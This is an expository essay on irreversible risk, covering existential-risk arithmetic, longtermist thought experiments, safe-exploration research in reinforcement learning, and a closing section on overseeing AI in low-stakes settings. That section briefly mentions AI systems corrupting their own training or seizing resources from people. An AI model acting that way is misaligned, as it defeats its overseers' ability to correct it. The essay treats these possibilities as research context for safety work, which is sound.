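If humanity faces an extinction risk of r₁ in the first century, r₂ in the second, and so on, its chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ), or (1 − r)ⁿ if the risk is r every century. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, counting permanent collapse and permanent tyranny as well as extinction. If that risk recurred every century, humanity would have a 16% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for ten centuries and a one in 83 million chance of avoiding one for a hundred.

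A constant risk of extinction each century makes extinction certain eventually, but a risk that falls fast enough does not. As long as no century's risk is 100%, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite number.

The proof uses the fact that 1 − r is never more than e⁻ʳ, so the chance of surviving n centuries is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first n risks. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero. If the sum is finite, the risks after some century add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several disasters happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so a civilisation that survives that century has a better than even chance of lasting for ever. It also has some chance of surviving that century, because it faces only finitely many risks up to then,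 each below 100%.

| Risk per century | Sum of the risks | Survive 10 centuries | Survive 1,000 centuries | Survive for ever | Expected number of centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one in six | Infinite | 16% | Practically 0 | 0 | 5 |
| One in six for three centuries, then one in 1,000 | Infinite | 57% | 21% | 0 | 580 |
| One sixth divided by the number of the century | Infinite | 60% | 28% | 0 | Infinite |
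| One in six, then half as much each century | One third | 70% | 70% | 70% | Infinite |

If the risk starts at one sixth and halves every century, nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries, and extinction never happens in about 70% of histories. If the risk is one sixth in the first century, one twelfth in the second, one eighteenth in the third and so on, extinction is certain, but the expected number of centuries before it happens is infinite.

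The table also casts doubt on the claim that extinction does infinite harm. Extinction destroys the future that people would otherwise have had. If the risk is always one in six each century, that future has an expected length of five centuries, so its loss is finite. Taleb's claim that repeated risk makes ruin certain is therefore hard to reconcile with his claim that ruin does infinite harm. If the same risk keeps coming back, the expected future is short and its loss is finite, unless the value of each century grows fast enough to make up for the falling chance of reaching it. Taleb and his co-authors apply this reasoning to pedestrians, whose lives are bounded in any case, but not to civilisations.

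The claim that losing everything is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth is better supported, because people can rebuild after losing a tenth. This is a good reason to treat extinction as a very large loss, but not an infinite one.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that uncertainty about the size of shocks should make people more cautious, so someone who distrusts climate models has more reason to cut emissions. If shocks vary more widely around the same average, more of them are too large to recover from.

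Over long periods, however, uncertainty about the hazard rate itself has the opposite effect. Suppose the risk per century is permanently either zero or one in three, with equal probability. The average is one in six, as before, but the chance of surviving ten centuries is 51% instead of 16%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero. Survival is also evidence that the risk is zero. After one century without a catastrophe, the probability that it is zero rises from 50% to 60%.

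### A button that doubles the world's happiness

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum applies ergodicity to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. It discusses a question the economist Tyler Cowen once asked the philosopher William MacAskill. Should anyone press a button 200 times if each press has a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending the world?

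In the essay's simulation of 500 worlds, the last surviving world ended after 59 presses. Its author says expected value theory hides the effect of repetition, and thinks any consequentialist (someone who judges actions by their results) would refuse the 200 presses. The ergodic view would then give longtermists a principled reason to refuse without having to claim that each extra life matters less than the last.

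The expected value already includes the repetition. The chance of surviving all 200 presses is about one in 1.4 billion, and the world would then be 2²⁰⁰ times as happy. Multiplying the two gives an expected happiness about 10⁵¹ times today's, with every destroyed world counted as zero. As in the coin gamble, counting every round does not favour caution. One commenter on the forum accepts this and says that games of this kind are good for someone who is truly neutral about risk.

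Someone who wants to refuse therefore needs a different utility function. One commenter sets utility equal to the square root of happiness and considers a similar button with a 51% chance of doubling happiness and a 49% chance of ruin. Pressing it has an expected utility of 0.72, compared with 1 for not pressing, so a person with this utility function would refuse. But they would press Cowen's button, which has an expected utility of 1.27, and would keep pressing it all 200 times.

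A utility function with an upper limit gives a more familiar pattern. Suppose that happiness c has utility c/(1 + c), which never reaches 1, and that the world starts with c = 1. The first press raises expected utility from 0.50 to 0.60. If the world survives, the second raises it from 0.67 to 0.72. The third leaves it at exactly 0.80, and a fourth would lower it from 0.89 to 0.85. Someone with this utility function has reason to press the button twice but no more, because by then there is too much to lose. Maximizing ordinary expected utility over whole histories can therefore mean taking a risk of ruin a few times and then never again.

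With this function, doubling happiness counts for less when the world is already happy, an implication the essay's author hoped to avoid. Many longtermists do not want to say that of saving lives. The commenter seems right to answer that any rule whose advice depends on how much there is to lose has the same implication, including a rule based on ergodicity. Ford adds that the essay gives no positive reason for using the ergodic rule where it would replace expected value.

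The essay also uses a model with a constant extinction risk to argue that losing humanity's future is an infinite loss. Another commenter points out that the loss in this model is finite if happiness stays level. It would be infinite only if happiness grew exponentially, at least as fast as the chance of survival shrank. A civilisation spreading through space in all directions at the speed of light would grow only with the cube of time.

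The essay's most practical example is funding laboratories that hunt for dangerous viruses so that others can prepare vaccines. Each grant might look like the best available by expected value, yet a funder who kept making them could raise the risk of extinction. This could well happen, because the first few laboratories may find most of the viruses worth finding, while the twentieth adds little knowledge and about the same chance of a leak. But a funder who evaluates the twentieth laboratory with the figures for the first has miscalculated the expected value, and can correct the mistake without a new theory.

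### Whether the dangerous period ends

Ord does not expect the one-in-six risk to recur forever. He thinks humanity entered an unusually dangerous period with the first atomic bomb test in 1945, because its power to destroy itself had outgrown its wisdom. He considers the present level of risk unsustainable and expects the period to last a few centuries at most, ending when people either reduce the risk to a sustainable level or destroy themselves. Philosophers use the name "time-of-perils hypothesis" for the claim that risk is high now but will soon be low.

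The fact that such a high risk can't last does not support the hopeful half of this claim, because extinction would also end the dangerous period. Expecting survivors to be safe requires a further reason.

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much depends on that reason. Suppose that each century humanity survives has value v and that the risk is always r. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, raises the chance of getting through by fr, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv.

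The risk r cancels out, so removing all of this century's risk (f = 1) is worth exactly one century's value, whether that risk was one in six or one in a million. If the effort instead removes a fixed amount of risk, say one percentage point, it is worth less when the risk is higher. The gain is 6% of a century's value if the risk is one in six in every century, and a whole century's value if it is one in a hundred. Getting through this century is worth less if the next one is just as dangerous, so people who think that extinction risk is very high can't simply infer that reducing it is astronomically valuable.

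Thorstad considers whether the result still holds if later centuries are better than this one. If value grows steadily, so that the second century is worth 2v and the third 3v, the gain is fv/r. At Ord's level of risk, that is six centuries' worth, which is more than before but far from astronomical. The result changes much more if the risk later falls. The next table shows the gain from removing all of this century's risk, measured in centuries of constant value, if the risk is one in six during the dangerous period and lower afterwards.

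| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 116 | 1,158 |
| 10 | 4 | 33 | 324 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Thorstad argues that the gain is very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, even a very safe future afterwards adds almost nothing, because humanity would be very unlikely to reach it. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep the average risk below about one in 14 million per century. Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century, so people would have to reduce that too.

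Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a steep fall in risk. Settlements on other planets would protect people from an asteroid, but much less from a hostile AI that could follow them there. People may become wiser, but the claim that they will do so within a few centuries needs an argument. Economists have modelled societies that spend more on safety as they grow richer, so that risk first rises and then falls. Thorstad objects that these models treat risk as a by-product of consumption, whereas the people who give the highest estimates of risk mostly fear new technology.

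A pessimistic essay on the forum LessWrong argues that risk might stay high because protection against extinction costs money now and benefits everyone later, including rivals who paid nothing. Companies, leaders and countries that pay for it therefore tend to lose to those that don't, and willingness to pay declines over time. Commenters reply that countries did agree to stop making ozone-destroying chemicals, and that a richer world can spend more on safety without spending a larger share of its wealth. One adds that a single very capable world power could, like extinction, be an absorbing state. If that state were safe, extinction would no longer be certain.

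These arguments don't settle how risk will change, but a longtermist may not need to know. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will always be one in six per century and gives a 1% chance to three dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. Removing this century's risk is then worth about 13 centuries on average, and more than 11 of them come from the hypothesis this person considers almost certainly false. Thorstad's result therefore shows that the enormous estimates depend on the time of perils, not that reducing extinction risk has little value. Readers who distrust arguments from small chances of huge gains will give those estimates less weight.

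His result also covers only efforts that change the risk in a single century. If the risk were a constant one in six per century, halving it in every century would raise the expected future from 5 centuries to 11. An institution or safety technique that keeps working can therefore be worth several times as much as a success that has to be repeated each century.

### When every option carries some risk

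Taleb and colleagues want policymakers to change their options until none of them can end in ruin. But doing nothing can also end in ruin, because asteroids, pandemics and nuclear weapons would remain threats even if everyone avoided new ventures. A rule that forbids any option with some chance of ruin would therefore forbid every option. If the rule instead treats each such option as infinitely bad, it cannot rank them, just as expected logarithmic utility cannot rank gambles that might leave someone with zero wealth.

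Taleb and his co-authors reply that some risks are practically zero, because life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because if life had ended, nobody would be here to notice. Every observer therefore finds an unbroken record, even on a planet where life survived by luck. The record is also of little use for judging the risks in a world with nuclear arsenals and engineered viruses, which is the world people would be leaving alone.

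Suppose that a civilisation faces a risk of 0.1% per century and could build a technology that lowers it to 0.01% (invented figures). Building it carries a single 1% risk of extinction. The bare rule says not to build it. But from the twelfth century on, the civilisation that built it is more likely to be still alive, and after a thousand centuries its chance is 90%, against 37% for the one that abstained. The ruin theorem applies to waiting as much as to acting. (Taleb and his co-authors compare using modified crops against famine to playing Russian roulette to escape poverty; Nick Bostrom rejects that comparison for superintelligence, since people who wait are also dying.)

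Their best reply is that people who intervene in complex systems underestimate what can go wrong. They warn that a measure meant to prevent one catastrophe often creates another, and they would rather remove the source of a danger than add something new to control it. In the example, if the real risk of building the technology were 20%, it would take 248 centuries instead of 12 for the builders to come out ahead. That is a strong reason to distrust a 1% estimate, especially one from the people who want to build. But it only addresses the size of the risk, which somebody still has to compare with the risk of waiting. Some dangers, such as an asteroid, also can't be removed by giving something up.

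The rule still fails if it exempts small risks. If policymakers may disregard any risk below one in a million, they can approve 10,000 separate projects just under that threshold and accept a total risk of about 1%. A limit has to apply to the total, so policymakers still have to add up the risks, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

Another fix is to choose the option that makes eventual ruin least likely. This ranks options only when the risks of at least one of them add up to a finite total. In the example both risks last for ever, so both civilisations end with probability 1 and the options tie again. Comparing expected centuries of survival breaks the tie, with 999 for the civilisation that abstains and about 9,900 for the one that builds. But that method trades survival time off against risk, so it returns to weighing harms against benefits, with extinction counted as a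 very large but finite harm.

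## A learning agent that must explore where some mistakes are permanent

The delivery robot's owner knew that the crowd carried a 1% risk, and so could compare the two routes. A robot that starts without this figure has to learn it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, the agent usually finds out what an action does by trying it, which is a poor way to learn which actions would destroy it.

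Theorists judge a learning method by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with a benchmark, usually the best policy (rule for choosing actions) for the environment. They want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average loss per step shrinks to zero. In simple problems, regret often grows like the square root of the number of steps, so after a million steps it is about 1,000 points, or a thousandth of a point per step. But nearly all proofs that the average loss shrinks to zero assume that the agent can recover from any mistake, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

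### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues use a very small problem to show why theorists need an assumption of this kind. An agent chooses once between two actions, without knowing which leads to Heaven and which to Hell. It earns 1 point on every later step in Heaven and nothing in Hell, and it can't leave either place.

Suppose the agent picks action 1 with probability q and T steps follow. If action 1 leads to Hell, the agent's expected regret is qT. If action 2 leads to Hell, it is (1 − q)T. These add up to T, so in at least one of the two worlds the agent's expected regret is at least T/2. More intelligence would not help, because the agent has to choose before it has any evidence. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a nearly identical pair of worlds to prove that no algorithm can succeed in both.

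Refusing to choose doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent could earn half a point per step by staying where it is, it would avoid Hell, but in both worlds it would earn T/2 less than it would in Heaven.

If Hell had an exit that took ten steps to reach, the problem would be easy. The agent could try one action and, if it led to Hell, leave and take the other, losing about ten points no matter how long it kept running.

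### How the usual guarantees avoid the problem

Many guarantees are for episodic learning, in which the environment returns to its starting state after a fixed number of steps. This fits a video game or a simulator reasonably well. Kosoy objects that it does not fit a spaceship or a surgical operation if the simulator leaves out some real-world intricacies. In surgery, a new patient may count as a reset for the algorithm, but that does not undo any harm to the previous patient.

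Other guarantees require the MDP to be "communicating", meaning the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. This is recoverability, though many reinforcement learning papers call it ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, explain it informally as the assumption that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complain that authors present it as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems.

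A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to redefine regret by comparing the agent, at each step, with the best policy from the state it has already reached. Every action in Hell is equally bad, so an agent there is doing as well as it can, and its regret stops growing. The next table shows how an agent scores under each approach if it picks Hell on its first try and has 1,000 steps remaining.

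| Assumption | Regret of an agent that first picks Hell |
|---|---|
| The world resets every 10 steps | About 10 |
| Hell has an exit 10 steps away | About 10 |
| Regret counts only from the state already reached | 0 after the first choice |
| None of these | 1,000 |

In the first two rows, the agent recovers. In the third, it stays in Hell forever, yet this still counts as a success under the definition. Kosoy adds that algorithms with good regret in this sense, if they are meant for a wide enough range of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter because they keep trying actions at random.

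### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel limit an agent's exploration to policies that leave it a good enough chance of getting home, much as a careful skier avoids a valley with no lift. Their agent begins with a belief, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in. They imagine that someone calls the agent home at a random moment. An exploration policy is δ-safe if some return policy would then get the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief and over chance. The agent looks for the δ-safe policy from which it would learn the most.

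The same return policy has to work across the possible environments. If the agent is certain that a way home exists but doesn't know whether it is the upper or the lower path, and can't try both, going out is unsafe. A list of forbidden places would not be enough to keep the agent safe, because a safe policy and an unsafe one may take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do next.

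Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter test, which subtracts a penalty for moves with uncertain results and which a computer can run quickly. Every policy that passes is δ-safe, though the test also rejects some δ-safe policies.

They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, with heights taken from satellite images. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. The table shows how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, had fallen after 15,000 steps.

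| Required chance of getting back | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Some caution therefore helped the rovers learn, but further caution made them learn less. The rover that accepted a 30% risk of being stranded learned almost five times as much as the one that accepted 2%. No rover could meet a requirement of 100% safety.

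The 98% applies to each plan rather than to the whole mission. The algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats its current position as home, so the risks of successive plans can add up, as the risks of successive centuries do for a civilisation.

The method works on Mars because the rover has a map from orbit and can detect a slope before going down it. In Heaven or Hell, the agent has no such information in advance. A rule that requires being able to return also forbids Heaven along with Hell, since the agent can't leave either. People who want to keep every choice reversible face the same difficulty, because they would have to give up permanent improvements to avoid permanent disasters.

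Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) make the need for prior knowledge explicit in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*. They require the agent to stay within a safety limit at every step, as the operator of a power grid must. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of an episode and rules out any action that might lead to a state with no safe continuation. Its regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes.

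To achieve this, the agent must know from the start one safe way through a whole episode, or it could not complete the first one safely. It must also know which states each action might lead to, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues argue that no safe algorithm can have sublinear regret without knowing these possible next states. Otherwise, the agent might never try the best action because it wrongly thinks the action could lead to an unsafe state, or it might enter an unsafe state it hadn't known was possible. The agent also gets a noisy measurement of how close each step came to the limit, so it can learn about danger without crossing the limit.

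### An agent that tries everything

If an agent has no such knowledge, designers might settle for a much weaker standard than low regret. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, require only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This is the standard by which an agent in Hell succeeds. They prove that, under one further assumption, even an agent built to meet this standard will be destroyed or disabled.

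Their theorem covers every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired precision. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the expected reward from now on, weighted so that the distant future counts for less and scaled so that 1 is the maximum. The theorem uses three definitions:

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between the value of its policy and the highest possible value from the same point goes to zero with probability 1.
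- An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable kind of situation recurs without end, and in each such situation a fixed computable plan, followed for a fixed number of steps, would bring about the event with a probability above some fixed positive number ε. Otherwise the event "becomes inaccessible".
- The No Heaven Assumption is that, in the true environment, the agent's value does not approach 1. The agent can receive the maximum reward again and again, but it can't settle into nearly maximal reward forever.

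By Theorem 1, if the true environment satisfies the No Heaven Assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

The proof depends on a hypothesis that no experience can rule out. For any plan the agent has tried a thousand times without success, there is a computable environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far but will give the maximum reward forever once the agent tries the plan again. An agent guaranteed to do well in every computable environment has to do well in that one too, so it must try again, and the same is true after a million attempts. The agent therefore tries every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

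The same reasoning applies to the agent's own destruction. If some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, endless attempts make destruction certain, as with the delivery robot's endless trips through the crowd. The agent can escape this only if destruction stops being accessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world could normally find some way to destroy itself. Similarly, a hospital that takes away even a patient's pens makes the patient safer but also limits what the patient can do.

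Theorem 2 gives a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which need to reach the optimum only on average over time. For them, either the event happens or opportunities for it become so rare that their long-run frequency can't stay above zero.

"Incapacitated" is a stronger word than the theorem supports on its own. Destruction would also be inaccessible to an agent in a world that contained nothing dangerous, or in one where engineers had removed every danger without otherwise limiting the agent. Cohen and colleagues accept that a chess program that can't destroy itself is not incapacitated. Their reading rests on a judgement that, in the real world, the abilities that make an agent useful are mostly the ones that let it do harm. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent could satisfy it and still work safely for centuries.

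The theorem covers more than its title suggests, because the event need not concern the agent. It could be the destruction of a city. Whatever its rewards, an agent of this kind would eventually destroy the city or lose every lasting opportunity to do so, because it would have to rule out that destroying the city leads to Heaven.

The natural response is to stop requiring asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian agent, which weighs hypotheses by their probability and is free to stop exploring. One button always gives half a point. A second button gives nothing until some unknown moment and a full point ever after, but there is a 50% chance that the moment never comes. At the start, trying the second button once has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for leaving it alone. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it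 will never work rises to 99%. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent never tries the button again.

This agent accepts that it may miss a permanent improvement, because the chance of one is too small to justify trying for it. Most people reason the same way. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. But a Bayesian agent's safety depends on its initial beliefs, and it will jump if it starts out too confident that jumping is harmless.

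### Changing what the agent maximises

Some researchers have instead tried to make reinforcement learning more robust by replacing the expected value with a time average. In a 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues gave the coin gamble to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used learning algorithm. PPO could choose what fraction of its wealth to stake on each toss, and it trained on 100,000 games. They then ran the trained policy 100 times, for 1,000 tosses each, with a starting wealth of 100. They repeated the experiment with one change, rewarding PPO for increases in the logarithm of its wealth.

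| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |

With the ordinary reward, PPO learned to stake too much, and nearly every run lost almost everything. When the researchers ran the same policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,000, because a sample that large includes a few enormous wins. PPO had therefore learned roughly the behaviour its reward favoured, and using the logarithm improved the result by changing that reward. The improvement was incomplete, however. A fixed stake of about 10% would give almost exactly the median and mean in the second row, whereas the growth-maximising stake of 25% would give a median of about 50,000.

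In the coin gamble, researchers can derive the right transformation, the logarithm, from the rules. For other environments, Baumann and colleagues estimate a transformation from data. They record how much the total reward fluctuates at each level, then rescale the total so that the fluctuations are about the same size at every level. This improved results on the pole-balancing task and on a simulated robot arm.

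In *Beyond expected value*, Sheng and Baumann (2025) avoid the transformation by having the agent maximise a weighted mixture of expected reward and long-run growth. They estimate growth with a modified geometric mean, which adds the rewards over a window of N steps and takes the Nth root of the total, keeping its sign. On pole balancing and a simulated moon landing, most mixtures gave a higher median reward than the standard method.

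These methods help when an agent knows the odds, or can learn them without serious losses, and the ordinary reward favours gambles that ruin nearly every run. They do not make exploration safe. In Heaven or Hell, Heaven has the higher expected value, time average and geometric mean. The agent fails because it doesn't know which action leads there, and no transformation of the rewards can supply that information.

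The methods also require the kind of experience that a cautious agent would have to avoid. Baumann and colleagues need a record of the rewards from a complete run before they can estimate a transformation. They note in a later tutorial that, in the coin gamble, one run in which the agent stakes everything is enough to reveal how wealth changes. Such a run does no harm in a simulator. But if the delivery robot had to learn about the crowd from a run that showed what the crowd could do, it could not make another run afterwards.

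Sheng and Baumann's theory assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes absorbing states, the ones an agent can never leave. Their simulated lander can crash, but the crash isn't permanent because it ends the episode and a new lander appears.

### Asking someone who knows

If an agent can't safely learn about a trap from its own experience or from a better objective, it has to get that knowledge from somewhere else. A programmer could write it down, but Kosoy points out that much of what people know is intuitive and hard to formalise. She therefore lets the agent hand a decision to an advisor and observe both the advisor's action and its result.

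In Heaven or Hell, one such request is enough if the advisor knows which action leads to heaven. In general, Kosoy requires the advisor to be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the value achievable in the long run, and that in every state it takes a best action with probability above ε. An advisor could therefore choose badly most of the time and still qualify, as long as none of its bad choices is a trap.

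Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. At the start of each period, it picks a hypothesis at random, favoring more probable ones, and plans as though it were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor choose. Whenever the advisor acts, the agent can rule out every hypothesis under which a sane advisor would have avoided that action.

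The agent can become better than its advisor this way, because it learns from the advisor which actions are safe and then works out for itself which of them are best. If the agent cares about roughly the next H steps, its regret grows no faster than H to the power 3/4, and the number of requests grows no faster than H to the power 1/4. For H = 10,000, these are 1,000 points and 10 requests, before multiplying by constants, which can be large. Kosoy measures regret from the start against the best policy, so an agent that fell into Hell would fail her test.

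The guarantee still allows some risk. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so it may occasionally drop the true one and then enter a trap. The regret bound includes the resulting loss. The method also requires finitely many hypotheses and states, and its regret bound grows faster than the number of hypotheses.

Cohen and colleagues built an agent called Mentee that needs no such limits. Mentee hands control to a mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. Because it begins with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over control goes to zero. Its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

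The test of Mentee used a 10 × 10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor had the trap locations but otherwise moved at random. Mentee queried the mentor on about 7% of steps and did better than both the mentor and three agents that explored on their own.

But Mentee's guarantee has the same weakness as the redefined regret. It compares Mentee's performance with what the mentor would achieve from the point Mentee has reached, so Mentee would meet the guarantee even if it were already in a trap. Its exploration is safe, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still destroy itself when it is not exploring, by acting on a false belief.

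### A guarantee for states the agent has never seen

Plaut and colleagues measure regret from the start, as Kosoy does, but allow infinitely many states. This matters because an agent in the real world will probably never be in exactly the same situation twice. Their agent has no resets and no prior knowledge of the environment. On each of T steps it sees the current state and may ask what the mentor would do there. Regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus what the agent earns. The agent never sees its rewards, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

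To learn anything about a new state, the agent must be able to use what it learned in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation. Describe each state by n numbers, so that any two states s and s′ have a distance ‖s − s′‖. Let m(s) be the mentor's action in s, and let μ(s, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in s. The assumption is that, for some fixed number L,

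|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

If the agent does in s what the mentor did in s′, the chance of catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two states. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger jumped between those two sizes, a good description of the states would have to place the two spots far apart.

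The proof builds the agent in three steps, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions because each turns a new problem into an easier one.

1. **Asking less often.** They start with a standard algorithm that predicts the mentor's action on every step and always sees the right answer afterwards. The new version asks at random, about k times in T steps, and learns only from those answers. If the original makes R mistakes in k steps, the new one makes at most about R × T/k in T steps.
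2. **Avoiding catastrophe.** Before acting on a prediction, the agent looks for a similar state in which it asked for help and the mentor took the predicted action. If there is one within a distance ε, the agent goes ahead. If not, it asks and copies the answer. A mistake can then add at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes.
3. **Earning reward.** The same reasoning limits how far the agent's choices can lead it into worse states than the mentor's. Since a wrong turn can cost at most the reward of all the remaining steps, total regret is at most T + 1 times the added risk.

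With two dimensions and a million steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 10 mistakes and sets ε at 0.01. The added risk is then 0.1. The regret is 100,000 points, or 0.1 points per step, and the agent asks about 100,000 questions. Both regret and questions grow like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Because this exponent is always below 1, regret per step and questions per step both shrink to zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such proof for infinitely many states that doesn't rely on resets or recoverable errors.

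The exponent gets very close to 1 when states have many dimensions, as the next table shows (again without constants).

| Dimensions | Exponent | Share of the first million steps with a question | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

A description of a traffic scene or a patient could easily need more than ten numbers. With 100, the guarantee allows the agent to ask for help almost all the time for longer than any agent will exist. Covering a space with so many dimensions takes a huge number of questions, because each answer is useful only in similar situations. An earlier result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent for worlds where every error is recoverable, so irreversibility is not the cause. An initial set of recorded decisions could reduce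 the number of questions considerably.

Plaut and colleagues do not consider the algorithm ready for use. The algorithm has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation, and they describe this as a major open problem. The agent must also observe everything relevant about the current state and be given in advance a set of policies that includes the mentor's.

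### When the mentor does not know the danger either

The guarantee in Plaut and colleagues' paper compares the agent only with its mentor, who may be far from optimal. If the mentor in the Heaven or Hell example doesn't know which action leads where and tosses a coin, an agent that does the same has an expected regret of zero but a 50% chance of Hell. A mentor may also have a habit that carries an unnoticed 0.1% risk of disaster on each step. An agent that copies this mentor perfectly has no regret but a 63% chance of disaster within 1,000 steps.

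Kosoy's result does compare the agent with the best policy, but only because she assumes an advisor who never enters a trap, and her theorem doesn't cover advisors who might.

A mentor can be useful without understanding the danger. Cohen and colleagues observe that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions merely because these are complicated and unfamiliar, even if they would not recognise the danger. Asking a mentor to demonstrate can therefore be safer than asking the mentor to veto bad ideas, because a demonstration requires only that the mentor's own habits be safe, not that the mentor see what is wrong with a dangerous sequence.

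But habits are good evidence only about situations that people have often been in and survived. A surgeon's routine contains lessons from many earlier operations, including some lessons the surgeon could not explain. Nobody has such a routine for an entirely new machine or procedure. Plaut and colleagues' agent would not notice the difference, because it asks for help when a state is unfamiliar to itself and never checks whether the state is familiar to the mentor. The mentor always answers, and the agent treats a guess the same as expert knowledge.

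An agent without a competent mentor might do better to abstain when it is unsure. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can abstain on any input and acts only when it can be sure that an error would not be catastrophic. Its expected regret is sublinear if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The paper also proves that sublinear regret is impossible if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe way to begin. Abstaining also doesn't protect an agent where doing nothing is unsafe.

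An agent and its mentor could both learn about an unknown danger if it first appeared in a milder form. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after surviving a bad case of food poisoning, though their model does not yet capture this kind of learning. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to that of parents, who try to arrange things so that a child may break an arm but not a neck. Learning this way depends on small accidents having the same causes as large ones. If a danger does no harm until it is fatal, people can learn very little about it from a long run of minor accidents, or of none.

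## Overseeing AI when only average performance is guaranteed

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that his field start with cases in which no failure is catastrophic the first time it happens. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, so that only its average behaviour over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. A situation is low-stakes only if, among other things, AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. Christiano states recoverability as an assumption, whereas many arguments take it for granted, and he leaves catastrophes as a separate problem.

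He argues that when the assumption holds, developers mainly need a good training objective. A model may do badly for a while on an unfamiliar kind of decision, but its errors in the meantime do little harm, and developers keep training it on the decisions that actually come up. They therefore don't have to foresee the difficult cases.

### Damage per decision and delay before retraining

Let ρ be the most value that any single decision can lose, k the delay before retraining (counted in decisions) and T the total number of decisions. Christiano wants a system that loses at most about ρk√T compared with an aligned one. The system can do roughly ρk of damage before it is retrained, and the setting is low-stakes only if that is small compared with the total value at stake.

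Suppose each decision can lose at most ρ = 1 unit, retraining lags 100 decisions behind, and the system makes a million decisions. Ignoring constants, the limit on total losses is 1 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units, a tenth of the million at stake. Over 100 million decisions, the limit is a hundredth of the total at stake. But if one decision can destroy everything, ρ is as large as the total. The limit then exceeds the total, so the guarantee doesn't rule out losing everything.

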